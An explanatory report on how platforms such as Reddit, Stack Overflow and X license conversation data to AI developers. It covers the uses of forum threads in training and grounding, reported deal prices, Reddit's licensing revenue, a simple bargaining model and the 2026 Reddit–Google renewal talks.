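# How the price of online conversation data affects who can build frontier AI

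## What conversation data is and how platforms came to sell it

Conversation data is the posts, comments and replies that people write to each other on a platform, along with the votes that other readers cast on them. The term can also include private chats and recorded calls. Some of the largest archives belong to Reddit, a site of discussion forums, to Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and to X, formerly Twitter. For years AI companies used this text without paying for it. Since 2023 some platforms have charged, which adds to the cost of building frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. That added cost, or the terms that come with it, may limit which companies can build such models, depending first on what a buyer gets.

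By the end of 2023, Reddit's archive held over one billion posts and over 16 billion comments across more than 100,000 active communities, or subreddits, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024) it prepared to sell shares to the public. Users asked for a recommendation twice a second on average, and each request drew 14 replies. That is roughly 63 million requests and 880 million replies a year. The archive has kept growing since. In its July earnings call, Reddit (2026) reported more than 130 million daily users, up from 73 million at the end of 2023.

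### How a conversation differs from an article

Suppose someone posts in a home repair subreddit that their dishwasher stops halfway through its cycle and shows an error code, and asks whether to repair it or buy a new one. One person advises cleaning the filter. Another disagrees, saying that the pump on this model tends to fail after about five years and that they replaced one last month for $40. A third jokes about washing up by hand. Two days later, the original poster reports that the pump was the problem. By then, the reply about the pump has 240 upvotes, the joke has 90 and the advice about the filter has 12.

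A repair manual might cover the same fault, but it would leave out the question as someone who doesn't know the answer would ask it, the several attempted answers that directly follow, the wrong guess and its correction, and the report from someone who had just done the job. Each reply in the thread has a date, so a reader can tell whether the advice is a month or ten years old. Users also rank the replies by voting. On Reddit, every post and comment starts with one upvote, voting is anonymous, and the votes determine how prominently the site shows each item.

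Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, stresses the candour of its conversations most. In 2023 he told the *New York Times* that people write things on Reddit that they would "only ever say in therapy, or A.A., or never at all". *Reddit will charge companies and organizations to access its data* (Gordon, 2023) repeats the remark. Huffman was about to start charging for access to those conversations, so this was partly a sales pitch. Reddit's votes are also a less reliable guide to accuracy than they seem, because people upvote what amuses them as well as what is true.

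### Four uses of one thread

**Pretraining** is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Software splits the dishwasher thread into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and the model adjusts its parameters to predict each token from those before it. It learns a tiny amount from this thread about dishwasher pumps and about how people ask, object and report back. The developer needs to collect the thread only once and can ignore the votes or use them only to decide which threads to include.

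**Post-training** then teaches the pretrained model to answer, converse and follow instructions. The structure of the thread matters much more at this stage. The simplest method shows the model a question and a good reply, and trains it to produce something similar. *LLUMI* (2026), which describes a system that drafts supportive replies to people in Reddit's mental health communities, starts this way, using comment scores to build the examples. It then makes 4,390 pairs, each with a better and a worse reply. In some pairs, the better reply is one of the two highest-scoring human comments and the worse one is the partly trained model's own attempt.

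Such pairs can also train a reward model, a second model that gives each reply a numerical score. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), researchers at the AI company Anthropic took pairs of Reddit comment sequences that differed only in the final comment, and labelled the one whose final comment had more upvotes as better. From the dishwasher thread, the reply about the pump would beat the reply about the filter. If the reward model gives these replies the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the standard formula for the probability that readers prefer A is

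$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula assigns a high probability to the choices voters made. The developer can then train the chatbot to write replies that score well. Nobody had to hire annotators to compare the forum's replies, because its users had already done so by voting.

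*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how useful these votes are by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model recognises the better of two answers, the version trained on Stack Exchange (the network that includes Stack Overflow) scored 84.4, the Reddit version 77.0 and the version trained on Quora, a question-and-answer site, 69.0. Pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone did almost as well as pairs from the whole network. The team, most of whom worked at the Chinese company Alibaba, then trained on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. When they added the resulting model to their own post-training, scores on in-house evaluations rose by 4% to 8%.

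So votes can help a serious developer, but a bigger forum is not necessarily a better source. A developer can also produce preference data without a forum's votes. According to *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), such data now often comes from language models that act as judges.

**Grounding** happens after training, while the model is answering someone. When a person types the error code into a chatbot, the system searches for relevant pages, finds the thread and gives its text to the model, which bases its answer on that text. The model doesn't need to have trained on the thread. Recent content matters a lot here, because the pump may have a new price or the manufacturer may have recalled the machine. In May 2024, Reddit and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a partnership that covered both training and the display of Reddit content, "especially on recent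 topics", as Counts and Ghaffary (2024) reported in *Sam Altman, leader of OpenAI and one of Reddit's largest investors*.

A **search index** is the oldest of the four uses. A search engine stores a copy of the thread, records which words occur in it, and offers a link to people who search for those words. Many people add "reddit" to their Google searches because, as Fortune (2024) put it, that can seem the only way to get a useful answer. Even without a fee, the platform benefits because people who follow the link see its advertisements. Training sends the platform no visitors, and grounding sends only those who click through to the source.

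The four uses call for different kinds of access. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) distinguishes a dataset, which is a curated collection of records, from a stream, which is a continuous feed priced by flow or access. Training can use a dataset that is updated occasionally, but grounding and search need something close to a stream. A developer that loses access to Reddit still has a model trained on old threads, but its chatbot can no longer look up new posts.

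### Who holds what

The people who wrote the dishwasher thread normally own the copyright in their posts. Users give the platform a broad licence to use those posts when they accept its terms of service. X's users, for example, keep their copyright and give the company a non-exclusive, royalty-free licence, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *Can You Prevent AI From Scraping Your Website Data?* "Non-exclusive" means that users can still license the same words to anyone else.

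X doesn't claim to own what its users publish. In X's lawsuit against Bright Data, a company that collects and sells web data, Judge William Alsup said this was because ownership would endanger the legal protections that shield X from liability for that material, Courthouse News reported. X also told the court that it claims no copyright in uncreative material such as lists of followers, according to the order in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024). Vote counts seem to be the same sort of material, although the order does not deal with them.

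The platform does control access. It runs the servers and decides what visitors can see without logging in and how many requests each visitor may make. It also runs the API (application programming interface), a channel through which other software can request posts in structured form. X said in the same case that since July 2023 it had shown most of its content only to people who log in, while allowing Google to collect certain posts. A platform that sells conversation data is therefore mostly selling permission and a convenient feed. How far it can stop a company from taking public posts without permission is disputed in court.

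Control of access also lets the platform attach conditions. Reddit's policy of May 2024 forbids licensees to use posts that have since been deleted, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024). A platform can also sell the same archive many times, because data is a non-rival good, meaning that one buyer's use leaves no less of it for the next. The people who wrote the posts seldom get a share of the money. Of 24 major data deals of all kinds that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, 7 paid the original creators and 17 paid only the intermediary. They count Reddit's users among the creators who were not paid.

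### From free use to the first licences

One of the first large uses of Reddit in AI drew on its users' judgement of web pages rather than on what they wrote. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presented GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model trained on WebText, a collection of millions of web pages. To find pages of decent quality, OpenAI followed links that Reddit users had posted and kept those with at least 3 karma, Reddit's measure of net votes. The links ran up to December 2017, and the developers then removed duplicates and Wikipedia pages, according to *WebText Background*, part of the documentation for OpenWebText2, an open successor to WebText. Paying people to sort the web by hand would have been expensive, but Reddit's voters had already done a version of that work for free.

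Developers later used the conversations themselves. In 2021, Anthropic's researchers took their Reddit pairs from Pushshift, a freely downloadable archive. By 2023, Google and OpenAI had said they trained models on Reddit data.

Twitter was the first to end free use of its API, early in 2023, under its new owner Elon Musk. The new $100-a-month plan covered 10,000 tweets, or one cent per tweet, and plans for large users ran from $42,000 to $210,000 a month, according to Nieman Lab. Musk gave spam as the reason, but the charges fell on academics, who had published more than 17,500 papers using Twitter data since 2020, according to WIRED's *Twitter's $42,000-per-Month API Prices Out Nearly Everyone*.

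Reddit followed on 18 April 2023, and Huffman did blame AI. Gordon reported that Huffman objected to giving valuable conversations to some of the world's largest companies for nothing. Reddit also began requiring permission to train AI models on its data. Around the same time, Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, said that his site would charge too. He said that training on its answers broke its terms, which require credit to the site and to each answer's author.

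Reddit charged 24 cents per 1,000 API calls, or requests for data. It estimated that 98% of apps would stay below the threshold for payment (Fortune, 2023). Apollo, a popular independent app for reading Reddit, was far above it. In Engadget's *Reddit app developer says the site's new API rules will cost him*, Apollo's sole developer, Christian Selig, calculated that the 7 billion requests the app had made in the previous month would cost about $1.7 million at the new rate, or $20 million a year. An average user made 344 requests a day, which would cost about $2.50 a month, while most subscribers paid 99 cents. Reddit disputed the estimate and suggested that apps could make fewer requests, but Selig decided to close Apollo at the end of June.

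A large AI company could easily have afforded the same rate. Reddit's archive held roughly 17 billion posts and comments at the end of 2023, and making one call for each would have cost about $4 million, a fifth of Apollo's yearly estimate. The cost would have been lower because a company that trains models can fetch a thread once and keep it, while an app fetches popular threads repeatedly for its users. The rule about permission therefore mattered more to AI developers than the rate did, and the price of permission was negotiable.

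Reddit also had motives besides AI. Huffman told the Associated Press that supporting heavily used outside apps cost the company millions of dollars. Reddit staff also told the developer of an outside reading app that the company lost out when people did not use its official app, according to the developer, whose account Gordon reported.

On 12 June users began a protest in which volunteer moderators closed their subreddits to the public. Nearly 9,000 subreddits closed that week and more than 4,000 were still closed on the Friday, according to a count cited by the Associated Press in Fortune's *Reddit is grappling with a user protest* (2023). Moderators worried about losing outside apps they used against spam and abuse, and blind users depended on some of these apps because the official one worked badly with screen readers. Reddit exempted moderation tools and some non-commercial accessibility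 apps but kept its price. Huffman said the closed subreddits would reopen even if that meant finding new moderators. The charges took effect on 1 July.

In its draft filing of February 2024, Reddit described two data products. One was paid API access above certain limits, for purposes such as outside apps and market analysis, and the other was data for training models. Non-commercial use of the API stayed free. Later that month, Google and Reddit announced a licence letting Google "display, train on, and otherwise use" Reddit's content, according to a Google statement quoted in Engadget's *Reddit is licensing its content to Google*.

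## What AI developers pay and what the contracts give them

Google's announcement gave no price for its licence, which is normal in this market. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) collected 73 publicly known data deals of all kinds and found no public price for 57. Outsiders piece together the other prices from company filings, news reports citing people familiar with the terms, and their own calculations.

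The table covers sales of conversation data and similar text, such as blog posts and reviews. "Disclosed" means a party to the deal published the fact, "reported" means it comes from journalists or researchers, and "inferred" means someone worked it out from other facts.

| Seller and buyer | Date | Price | Length | Permitted uses | Exclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, Google | January 2024 (reported) | About $60m a year (reported) | Probably three years (inferred) | Training, display and other uses (disclosed) | No (inferred) |
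| Reddit, OpenAI | May 2024 (disclosed) | $50m to $60m a year (reported) or $70m a year (inferred) | Not public | Display in ChatGPT (disclosed), training (reported) | No (inferred) |
| Stack Overflow, Google | 2024 (reported) | Not public | Not public | Use in Gemini, Google's AI models (reported) | No (inferred) |
| Stack Overflow, OpenAI | May 2024 (reported) | Not public | Not public | Supply of data to OpenAI's models (reported) | No (inferred) |
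| Tumblr and WordPress, OpenAI | 2024 (reported) | Not public | Not public | Training (reported) | No (inferred) |
| Tumblr and WordPress, Midjourney | 2024 (reported) | Not public | Not public | Training (reported) | No (inferred) |
| Yelp, Perplexity | 2024 (reported) | $25m (reported) | Not public | Suggestions in Perplexity's chatbot (reported) | Not public |
| X, any subscriber | 2023 (reported) | Up to $2.5m a year (reported) | Monthly plans (reported) | API access (reported) | No (inferred) |

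The $60 million figure first appeared in Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Is Said to Sign AI Content Licensing Deal Ahead of IPO* (2024), which cited people familiar with the matter and did not name the buyer. Reuters then named Google as the buyer, according to 404 Media. More than two years later, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026) still qualified the figure with "reportedly".

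The rows below Reddit's are based on a list that Jia and colleagues compiled, and some of its entries should be read with caution. The list dates Stack Overflow's deal with OpenAI to 2023, but the news story it cites is from May 2024. It marks the sales by Automattic's blogging services, Tumblr and WordPress, as confirmed, but the headline it cites is about future sales. The $2.5 million a year listed for X is the price of twelve months on the most expensive API plan that Twitter introduced in 2023, not a negotiated licence fee.

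The list also suggests that the rush to license forums was brief. None of its 11 entries for 2025 involves a forum, a question-and-answer site or a chat service. Most buyers that year signed with news organisations and academic publishers.

None of these licences appears to stop the platform from selling the same access to the buyer's rivals. Reddit, Stack Overflow and Automattic each found two buyers. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online journal, called Reddit's deal with OpenAI exclusive, but Google already had a licence from Reddit. A contract could still give one buyer a narrower exclusive right, such as a particular way of displaying posts, without outsiders knowing.

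### What the fee buys

Google's crawler, which collects web pages for its search engine, could already read Reddit's public threads, so it isn't obvious why Google would pay for a licence. Google's *An expanded partnership with Reddit* says the deal doesn't change how the company uses public pages its crawler can reach, including for training. So Google was claiming it could train on those pages without the licence.

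The licence gives Google access to Reddit's Data API, which delivers posts in real time and in structured form. A crawler has to revisit a page to check for changes, then work out from the layout which reply belongs to which comment. Software can get this information directly from the API. The extra speed is useful mainly for grounding.

Google also says it gets "enhanced signals" that help it understand Reddit's content, but doesn't name them. Votes are an obvious candidate. The signals might also include information that ordinary visitors can't see, which a developer couldn't get by crawling the site.

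The rest of the fee pays for permission. Its value depends on what courts would allow a developer to do without it, and a company that doubts Google's reading of the law will value it more. Permission also comes with conditions. Huffman declined to discuss the Google contract but told Bloomberg that typical terms can govern how long a summary of a Reddit post may appear in Google search, or whether a licensee must show Reddit's branding in AI-generated answers, Counts and Ghaffary reported. Both examples concern what the public sees, which a platform can check fairly easily, but it has little way of seeing what went into a training run.

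Reddit has a similar agreement with OpenAI. According to the companies' joint statement (OpenAI, 2024), OpenAI can use the same Data API for ChatGPT and new products. The statement does not include a price or duration.

Reddit also receives services and advertising business from the developers. Under its partnership with Google, Reddit can use Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for building AI applications, to improve its own search. OpenAI supplies models for new features on Reddit and has become an advertiser there. It isn't clear from the announcements whether Reddit gets a discount on these services. If it does, the cash fee understates what the developer gives up. Reddit presumably counts OpenAI's spending on advertisements as advertising revenue, so it wouldn't appear in licensing income.

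OpenAI's price is also an imperfect guide to the market because its chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of Reddit's largest shareholders when Reddit went public two months before the deal. OpenAI said that its chief operating officer led the partnership and that its independent directors approved it. That may have kept Altman out of the negotiation, but his stake meant the deal was still not quite at arm's length.

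### Reddit's licensing income

Reddit's filings provide firmer numbers than any report about a single contract. Before its share sale, the company said that in January 2024 it had signed data licensing agreements worth a combined $203 million, with terms of two to three years. It expected at least $66.4 million of revenue from them in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Reddit would receive most of the $203 million later, so Jia and colleagues are wrong to write that it had "banked" the sum by early 2024.

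Based on these figures, Google's contract seems more likely to run for three years than two. If Google pays $60 million a year, a three-year contract is worth $180 million. That leaves $23 million for the other buyers, or roughly $8 million to $12 million a year, and makes the yearly total about $70 million. A two-year contract would leave $83 million for the other buyers and make the yearly total between $88 million and $102 million. The $70 million total is much closer to the $66.4 million that Reddit expected for 2024, but this isn't proof, because $66.4 million was a minimum and some fees may rise over time.

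Since the share sale, the best evidence of Reddit's data licensing income has been the "other revenue" line in its accounts. That line also includes smaller items, such as Reddit Premium subscriptions, so licensing income can't be higher than the total. Other revenue rose from $15.2 million in 2023 to $114.7 million in 2024 and $140.0 million in 2025, according to Reddit's *3. Revenue* (2026), a note to its annual accounts.

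About 80% of that rise came in the first year. Reddit (2025) reported other revenue of $36 million in the third quarter of 2025, only 7% more than a year earlier. It was $36 million again in the fourth quarter, up 8%, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. This slow growth is consistent with fixed annual fees. Reddit's advertising revenue grew by about 75% in the same two quarters, so licence fees might have grown faster too if they had depended on use or audience size.

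Growth picked up in 2026. Reddit told investors that other revenue reached $43 million in the second quarter, and *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) reported $48 million in the third, up 35% from a year earlier. Contracts that Reddit already held don't seem to explain this growth. At the end of 2025, long-term contracts, mostly for content licensing, were due to bring in $118.9 million during 2026, or about $59 million per half-year. Other revenue for the second and third quarters totaled $91 million. Subscriptions and other small items might account for $8 million of the difference, if they are still about as large as they were in 2023. The remaining $24 million or so would have to come from new buyers, higher fees or some other product, and the accounts don't separate these.

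The same contracts were due to bring in only $24.8 million in 2027, so most of them must end around the start of that year. This makes the renewal talks unusually important.

Licensing is a small part of Reddit's business, even with the recent growth. Other revenue made up 8.8% of the company's total in 2024, 6.4% in 2025 and 5.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and almost all the rest came from advertising. However, a licence probably costs Reddit little to fulfil once the feed exists, so licensing may well account for a larger share of profit than of revenue.

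### Where the $70 million for OpenAI comes from

Many accounts put the price of the OpenAI deal at $70 million a year. CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025), for example, gives this as an estimate without explaining where it came from. The figure comes from a calculation Glenn Gabe posted on X after Reddit published its 2024 results. Schwartz repeated it in *OpenAI may pay Reddit $70M for licensing deal*. Reddit had told the trade magazine *Adweek* that AI licensing made up about 10% of its revenue, which was $1.3 billion in 2024, so licensing would be about $130 million. Google was thought to pay $60 million of that and OpenAI was the only other known buyer, which left $70 million for OpenAI.

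The first step's figure of $130 million for licensing is too high, because all other revenue in 2024, including licensing and the small items, was $114.7 million. "About 10%" was evidently rounded up from 8.8% or less. The same subtraction, starting from $114.7 million, leaves at most $54.7 million for OpenAI.

But OpenAI's annual fee could still be $70 million, even though the 2024 accounts show that the calculation behind that figure was wrong. OpenAI signed in the middle of May, so 2024 includes only about seven and a half months of its payments. At $70 million a year, that is about $44 million. Google's $60 million brings the total to $104 million, which fits within $114.7 million.

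The 2025 accounts are a better test because both contracts ran for the whole year. Reddit's other revenue was $140.0 million. Subtracting Google's $60 million and $15 million for the smaller items, assuming they stayed at their 2023 level, leaves $65 million for OpenAI and the other companies that signed in January 2024. If Google supplied $60 million of the $66.4 million that Reddit expected in 2024, the others pay at least $6 million, which leaves about $58 million for OpenAI.

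Reddit's contracted revenue for 2026 is consistent with this. If Google accounts for $60 million of the $118.9 million, OpenAI and all the other long-term licensees together account for about $59 million.

Both tests assume that Google pays $60 million. If it pays less, OpenAI could be paying more by the same amount. The tests also leave out any services and advertising OpenAI provides. Still, their results fit a fee of $50 million to $60 million a year, the range that Knowledge at Wharton attributes to Reuters, better than a fee of $70 million. It seems likely that OpenAI pays about as much as Google, or slightly less.

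### What a comment costs

An annual fee is hard to compare with other data prices, so it helps to convert it into a price per million tokens:

$$\text{price per million tokens} = \frac{\text{annual fee}}{\text{number of items} \times \text{tokens per item}} \times 1{,}000{,}000$$

Reddit now holds more than 27 billion posts and comments, according to Fischer. If they average 40 tokens each, or about 30 words, the archive contains about 1.1 trillion tokens, and Google's $60 million comes to about $56 per million tokens.

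One could also divide the fee by the new content alone. According to Reddit's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2024, users wrote 1.2 million posts and 9.7 million comments a day that December. At that rate, they would write about 4 billion items a year. If the average item is 40 tokens long, that is 160 billion tokens, and the price is $375 per million tokens. The 40-token average is a guess, so the table also shows half and double that length.

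| Average tokens per item | Price per million tokens, whole archive | Price per million tokens, one year's new items |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $111 | $750 |
| 40 | $56 | $375 |
| 80 | $28 | $188 |

The price is about 0.2 cents per item in the archive, or 1.5 cents per new item, and doesn't depend on the guess.

The more relevant column depends on what the buyer already has. Google had trained models on Reddit data before 2024, so it was mostly paying for new posts, better access and permission. A new company without an old copy would get 20 years of conversation for the same fee if its licence covered the archive. It would still have to pay every year to keep the feed. Over a three-year contract, it would pay $180 million, or about $167 per million tokens in the whole archive.

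These prices are also averages over very uneven material. A developer that filters out jokes, arguments and repetition might keep only a tenth of the tokens, and would then pay about $560 for each million it trains on, rather than the apparent $56.

Delivery probably accounts for little of the fee. At the 2023 metered rate, fetching each of the 27 billion items once would cost $6.5 million, and Google pays about nine times that every year. The comparison is rough because a constant feed can require many repeated calls, but it suggests that most of the fee is for permission and the extra signals.

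A developer that pays a fixed annual fee, rather than a charge per use, pays nothing extra for each chatbot answer that draws on Reddit. A developer with a billion users then pays far less per user than one with a million, unless the smaller company can negotiate a smaller fee. According to CJR, Reddit's executives have suggested a different model, in which Reddit would earn more as its content became more important to AI answers.

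### How this compares with news and books

News publishers get similar annual sums for far less text. OpenAI agreed to pay the newspaper publisher News Corp about $250 million over five years, according to Jia and colleagues, or about $50 million a year, which is close to what Google pays Reddit. To match Reddit's price of $56 per million tokens, News Corp's archive would have to contain about 900 billion tokens. At 800 words an article, that would be more than 800 million articles, surely far more than the company has ever published.

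Books cost even more. In one deal on the list, the publisher HarperCollins pays authors $2,500 per book. An 80,000-word book has about 107,000 tokens, so the author's payment alone is roughly $23,000 per million tokens, about 400 times the price of Reddit's archive or 60 times the price of its new posts.

Part of the gap probably reflects quality, since books are edited, unlike most comments. Ownership probably matters too. Publishers often hold the copyright in what they sell, or can get the author's agreement, so a publisher that refuses a deal can sue for copyright infringement. Reddit's users normally keep the copyright in their posts, so Reddit has to rely mostly on other claims.

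The prices also cover different things. Google's fee includes a live feed, which has no equivalent in the sale of a finished book. The 400-fold price difference therefore doesn't mean that a page of a novel is 400 times as useful to a model as a page of Reddit comments.

### Who receives the money

Only six of the 73 deals that Jia and colleagues studied mention any share of revenue for the people who made the data. Another 15 deals, worth $677.3 million in total, have a public price and no such share. They conclude that royalties for creators round to zero.

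The six deals involve stock photographers, voice actors, musicians, book authors and, in two cases, news publishers. None involves a forum or a social network. Developers deal directly with the photographers, voice actors and musicians who made the material, so they can hardly avoid the question of paying them. Reddit's users, by contrast, have already given the platform a broad licence before a developer seeks the data.

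The dollar comparison is weaker than it looks. The $677.3 million combines one year of Google's payments to Reddit with five years of OpenAI's payments to News Corp. The only public figure for creators is $2,500 per book from HarperCollins. The total for that deal depends on how many authors signed up, and payments under the other five deals are undisclosed. Creators may have received several million dollars or almost nothing, and the data don't show which. Also, four of the 73 entries are court disputes, not agreements.

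The count of six deals is more reliable than the dollar comparison, but it also depends on what companies chose to disclose. The proportion was higher in Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's smaller sample, but Reddit's users got nothing in that sample either.

Reddit users can earn money through its Contributor Program when other users reward their posts. Before its share sale, Reddit also set aside some shares for eligible users and moderators to buy, according to its draft filing. Neither scheme passes licence fees on to users.

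Jia and colleagues argue that leaving contributors out is bad for AI developers too, because the supply of good and varied data will eventually shrink. They propose a market that would pay for data according to its usefulness. A developer would train small models on samples from different sources and measure how much each source improved them. It would use the results to predict how much each source would improve a large model, and pay accordingly. Records attached to the data would show whose work it contained, so that the market could divide the payment among the contributors.

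The last step would be very hard for a forum, because a single thread can have dozens of authors and a training set can have millions. Developers also prefer to keep secret how they filter and mix their data, so it is difficult for anyone else to check which comments they used. The paper lists how to record contributions on this scale as an open problem.

If Reddit had paid its users all of its "other revenue" for 2025, and they wrote about 4 billion posts and comments that year, the average payment would have been 3.5 cents per item, or $35 for someone who wrote 1,000 comments. That would be unlikely to change how much most people write, since they already do it for nothing. Paying by usefulness could give much more to the few people whose answers are especially valuable, such as the one who knew about the dishwasher pump, but nearly everyone else would get even less.

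## How the price is bargained, and the Reddit–Google renewal

Reddit and AI developers negotiate the price of users' posts in private, without the users' involvement. There is no standard price, so the fee depends largely on what each side could do without a deal. Most of Reddit's long-term contracts seem to end around the start of 2027, and the company has been negotiating their replacements since 2025, above all with Google.

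### A simple model of the fee

Suppose a developer would gain $V$ from a licence, compared with the best it could do without one. The platform would lose $L$ by granting the licence, compared with refusing. Both are in dollars a year and leave out the fee itself. The developer won't pay more than $V$ and the platform won't accept less than $L$, so the fee $F$ has to fall somewhere between them. If the platform wins a share $b$ of the gap, then

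$$F = L + b(V - L)$$

The share $b$ runs from 0, where the fee just covers the platform's loss, to 1, where the fee equals the developer's entire gain.

$V$ depends on the developer's alternatives as much as on how useful the conversations are. A developer can train on an old copy of the archive, license a different forum, pay people to write examples, or collect public pages without permission and accept the legal risk. The better these alternatives work, the less a licence is worth. If Google is already allowed to use Reddit's public pages, as it claims, $V$ covers only the live feed, the extra signals and some protection from a lawsuit. $V$ rises when a licence covers more uses, or when more people ask the developer's chatbot questions that forums answer well.

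For the platform, lost visitors matter more than the small cost of running the feed. Someone who reads an AI summary of the dishwasher thread may never open the thread, and then Reddit can't show that person advertisements. A cheap deal may also lower what the next buyer expects to pay. But $L$ can be negative if the deal brings in visitors, as ordinary search links do.

The share $b$ depends on patience, deadlines and information. A platform whose investors expect a deal soon cannot easily wait. Google also knows how often its answers draw on Reddit, while Reddit has to estimate this from outside.

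Nobody outside Google knows $V$. Suppose, for illustration, that it is $120 million a year, the licence costs Reddit nothing, and the two sides split the gap equally. The fee is then $60 million a year, about what Google reportedly pays.

| Reddit's loss from the deal ($L$) | Fee ($F$) | Google's gain after the fee | Reddit's gain after its loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| –$60m (the deal brings visitors) | $30m | $90m | $90m |
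| $0 | $60m | $60m | $60m |
| $60m | $90m | $30m | $30m |
| $120m | $120m | $0 | $0 |
| $150m | No deal | – | – |

When $L$ is $150 million, Reddit needs at least $150 million and Google will pay at most $120 million. No fee suits both, so they do better without a deal.

The top row shows why a platform might ask for visitors as well as money. The fee is half what it is when the deal brings no visitors, but both companies end up better off. This assumes that sending people to Reddit costs Google nothing. In practice, someone who leaves Google's results page stops seeing its advertisements, so $V$ would fall somewhat.

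### What lost visitors could cost Reddit

Reddit's accounts allow a rough estimate of how large $L$ could get. According to Rijo, its advertising revenue in the four quarters to September 2026 was $690 million, $625 million, $762 million and $847 million, about $2.92 billion in total. Huffman told Fischer that "over 80% of our monetization" comes from the app and from logged-in users. That leaves less than $585 million from people who read the website without logging in, the group most likely to have arrived from a search engine.

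Google's $60 million is about a tenth of that. So if the licence caused Reddit to lose more than about a tenth of these visitors, the fee wouldn't cover the loss.

This calculation treats "monetization" as advertising revenue and assumes that revenue falls in proportion to visitors. It also assumes that everyone who reads the site without logging in came from a search engine. If only half of them did, about $290 million is exposed, and Reddit would have to lose a fifth of its search visitors before the loss matched the fee. However, the calculation understates the exposed revenue by leaving out some logged-in users who arrive through search and some new members who first find Reddit that way. Reddit's gross margin is above 91%, so a dollar of lost advertising revenue is nearly a dollar of lost profit.

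A loss of this size is quite possible. In October 2026, Reddit warned shareholders that its 130 million daily users could fall by a "low-double-digit percentage", or at least 13 million people, in the fourth quarter if search trends continued, Rijo reported. Jen Wong, Reddit's chief operating officer, told Fischer that logged-in users engage with the site about five times as much as logged-out visitors. If revenue is proportional to engagement, and logged-out visitors bring in the full 20% of revenue, then about 72 million of the daily users are logged out. Each would be worth about $8 a year, compared with about $40 for a logged-in user. Losing 13 million logged-out visitors would then cost Reddit about $105 million a year, well above Google's fee.

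The $8 figure is probably too high, since Reddit can also target ads better at logged-in users. Reddit can afford such a loss, because even $105 million is less than 4% of its advertising revenue. According to Rijo, the company still forecast revenue of about $1 billion for the quarter.

It is harder to determine how much of the loss belongs in $L$, which should include only the loss from visitors Reddit would keep by refusing the licence. If Google's AI answers would keep the same people away whether or not Reddit signs, losing them gives Reddit no reason to refuse.

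### The talks up to July 2026

Reddit learned early how much it depended on Google. Its traffic fell in 2025 after a change to Google's search algorithm made Reddit's communities less visible, The Desk (2025) reported. That July, Huffman told investors that "every variable has changed since we signed those first deals."

In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Reddit was in early talks with Google and OpenAI about new agreements. According to a summary in Sherwood News' *Reddit bounces on report that it’s in talks with Google, OpenAI*, Reddit wanted dynamic pricing, in which the fee changes over time instead of being fixed in advance. It also wanted an arrangement that would encourage users of the developers' AI products to contribute to Reddit. The first contracts apparently had neither. In the model, dynamic pricing would let the fee rise with $V$ as more answers came to rely on Reddit,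 and new contributors would reduce $L$.

Timing helps explain the first demand. Google launched AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results, in May 2024, about four months after it reportedly signed with Reddit. The two companies agreed on a price before anyone could measure how many visitors those summaries would keep on Google's page.

The talks became a public dispute on 21 July 2026, when the *Wall Street Journal* published "Google Was a Lifeline for Publishers. Now Some Are Thinking of Cutting It Off". Citing people familiar with the matter, the newspaper reported that Reddit had discussed shutting off Google's access to its content for AI use. Search Engine Roundtable's *Large Publishers Strongly Considering Blocking Google Search Completely* (2026) quotes the passage. Some later headlines overstated the report, including International Business Times' *Reddit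 Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026). The *Journal* had also reported that the companies were discussing a possible renewal, according to PPC Land's *Reddit and USA Today face Google exit as search traffic drops* (2026).

Reddit's shares fell about 9% the next day. The company said only that it was negotiating as any business should and that its goals hadn't changed. Its executives reportedly wanted Google to pay according to use (The Next Web, *Reddit may cut Google off from its content*, 2026), which suggests they had kept to the demand from the previous September.

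Huffman gave investors a fuller account on a 30 July call, where one analyst placed the renewals early in the first quarter of 2027. "These deals aren't binary," he said, according to Reddit's transcript. He said Reddit's content has separate value for training, for post-training, for grounding and as a search index, and he described training, ordinary search links and AI Overviews as "all independent decisions". Asked whether Reddit might stop licensing to Google and OpenAI altogether, he said the range of outcomes was wide. He also said more companies now wanted the data, for different purposes and at different scales.

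Negotiating training and grounding rights separately can produce a better deal than selling them together. Suppose that training rights are worth $40 million to Google and cost Reddit $5 million, while grounding rights are worth $80 million to Google and cost Reddit $100 million in lost visits. Together, the rights are worth $120 million and cost $105 million, which leaves $15 million for the companies to share. A licence for training alone leaves $35 million, so both companies could do better by dropping grounding, provided that Reddit could actually withhold it.

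Reddit announced no new agreement that day, and on 31 July its shares fell 21%, their steepest one-day drop since it went public. *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, attributed the fall to disappointment about licensing.

That can't be the whole explanation. The shares closed at $140.67, down about $37 each. Across Reddit's 207 million shares, counting those it may still have to issue, the loss was about $7.7 billion, or almost 130 years of Google's reported fee. Investors may have hoped for a far larger contract, but they also had a more basic worry, which an analyst on the call described to Huffman as a "user problem", especially in the United States. EMARKETER's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook* also cited falling referrals from Google, along with the dispute. Fear of a shrinking audience for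 advertisements could explain a much larger fall than the loss of one licence could.

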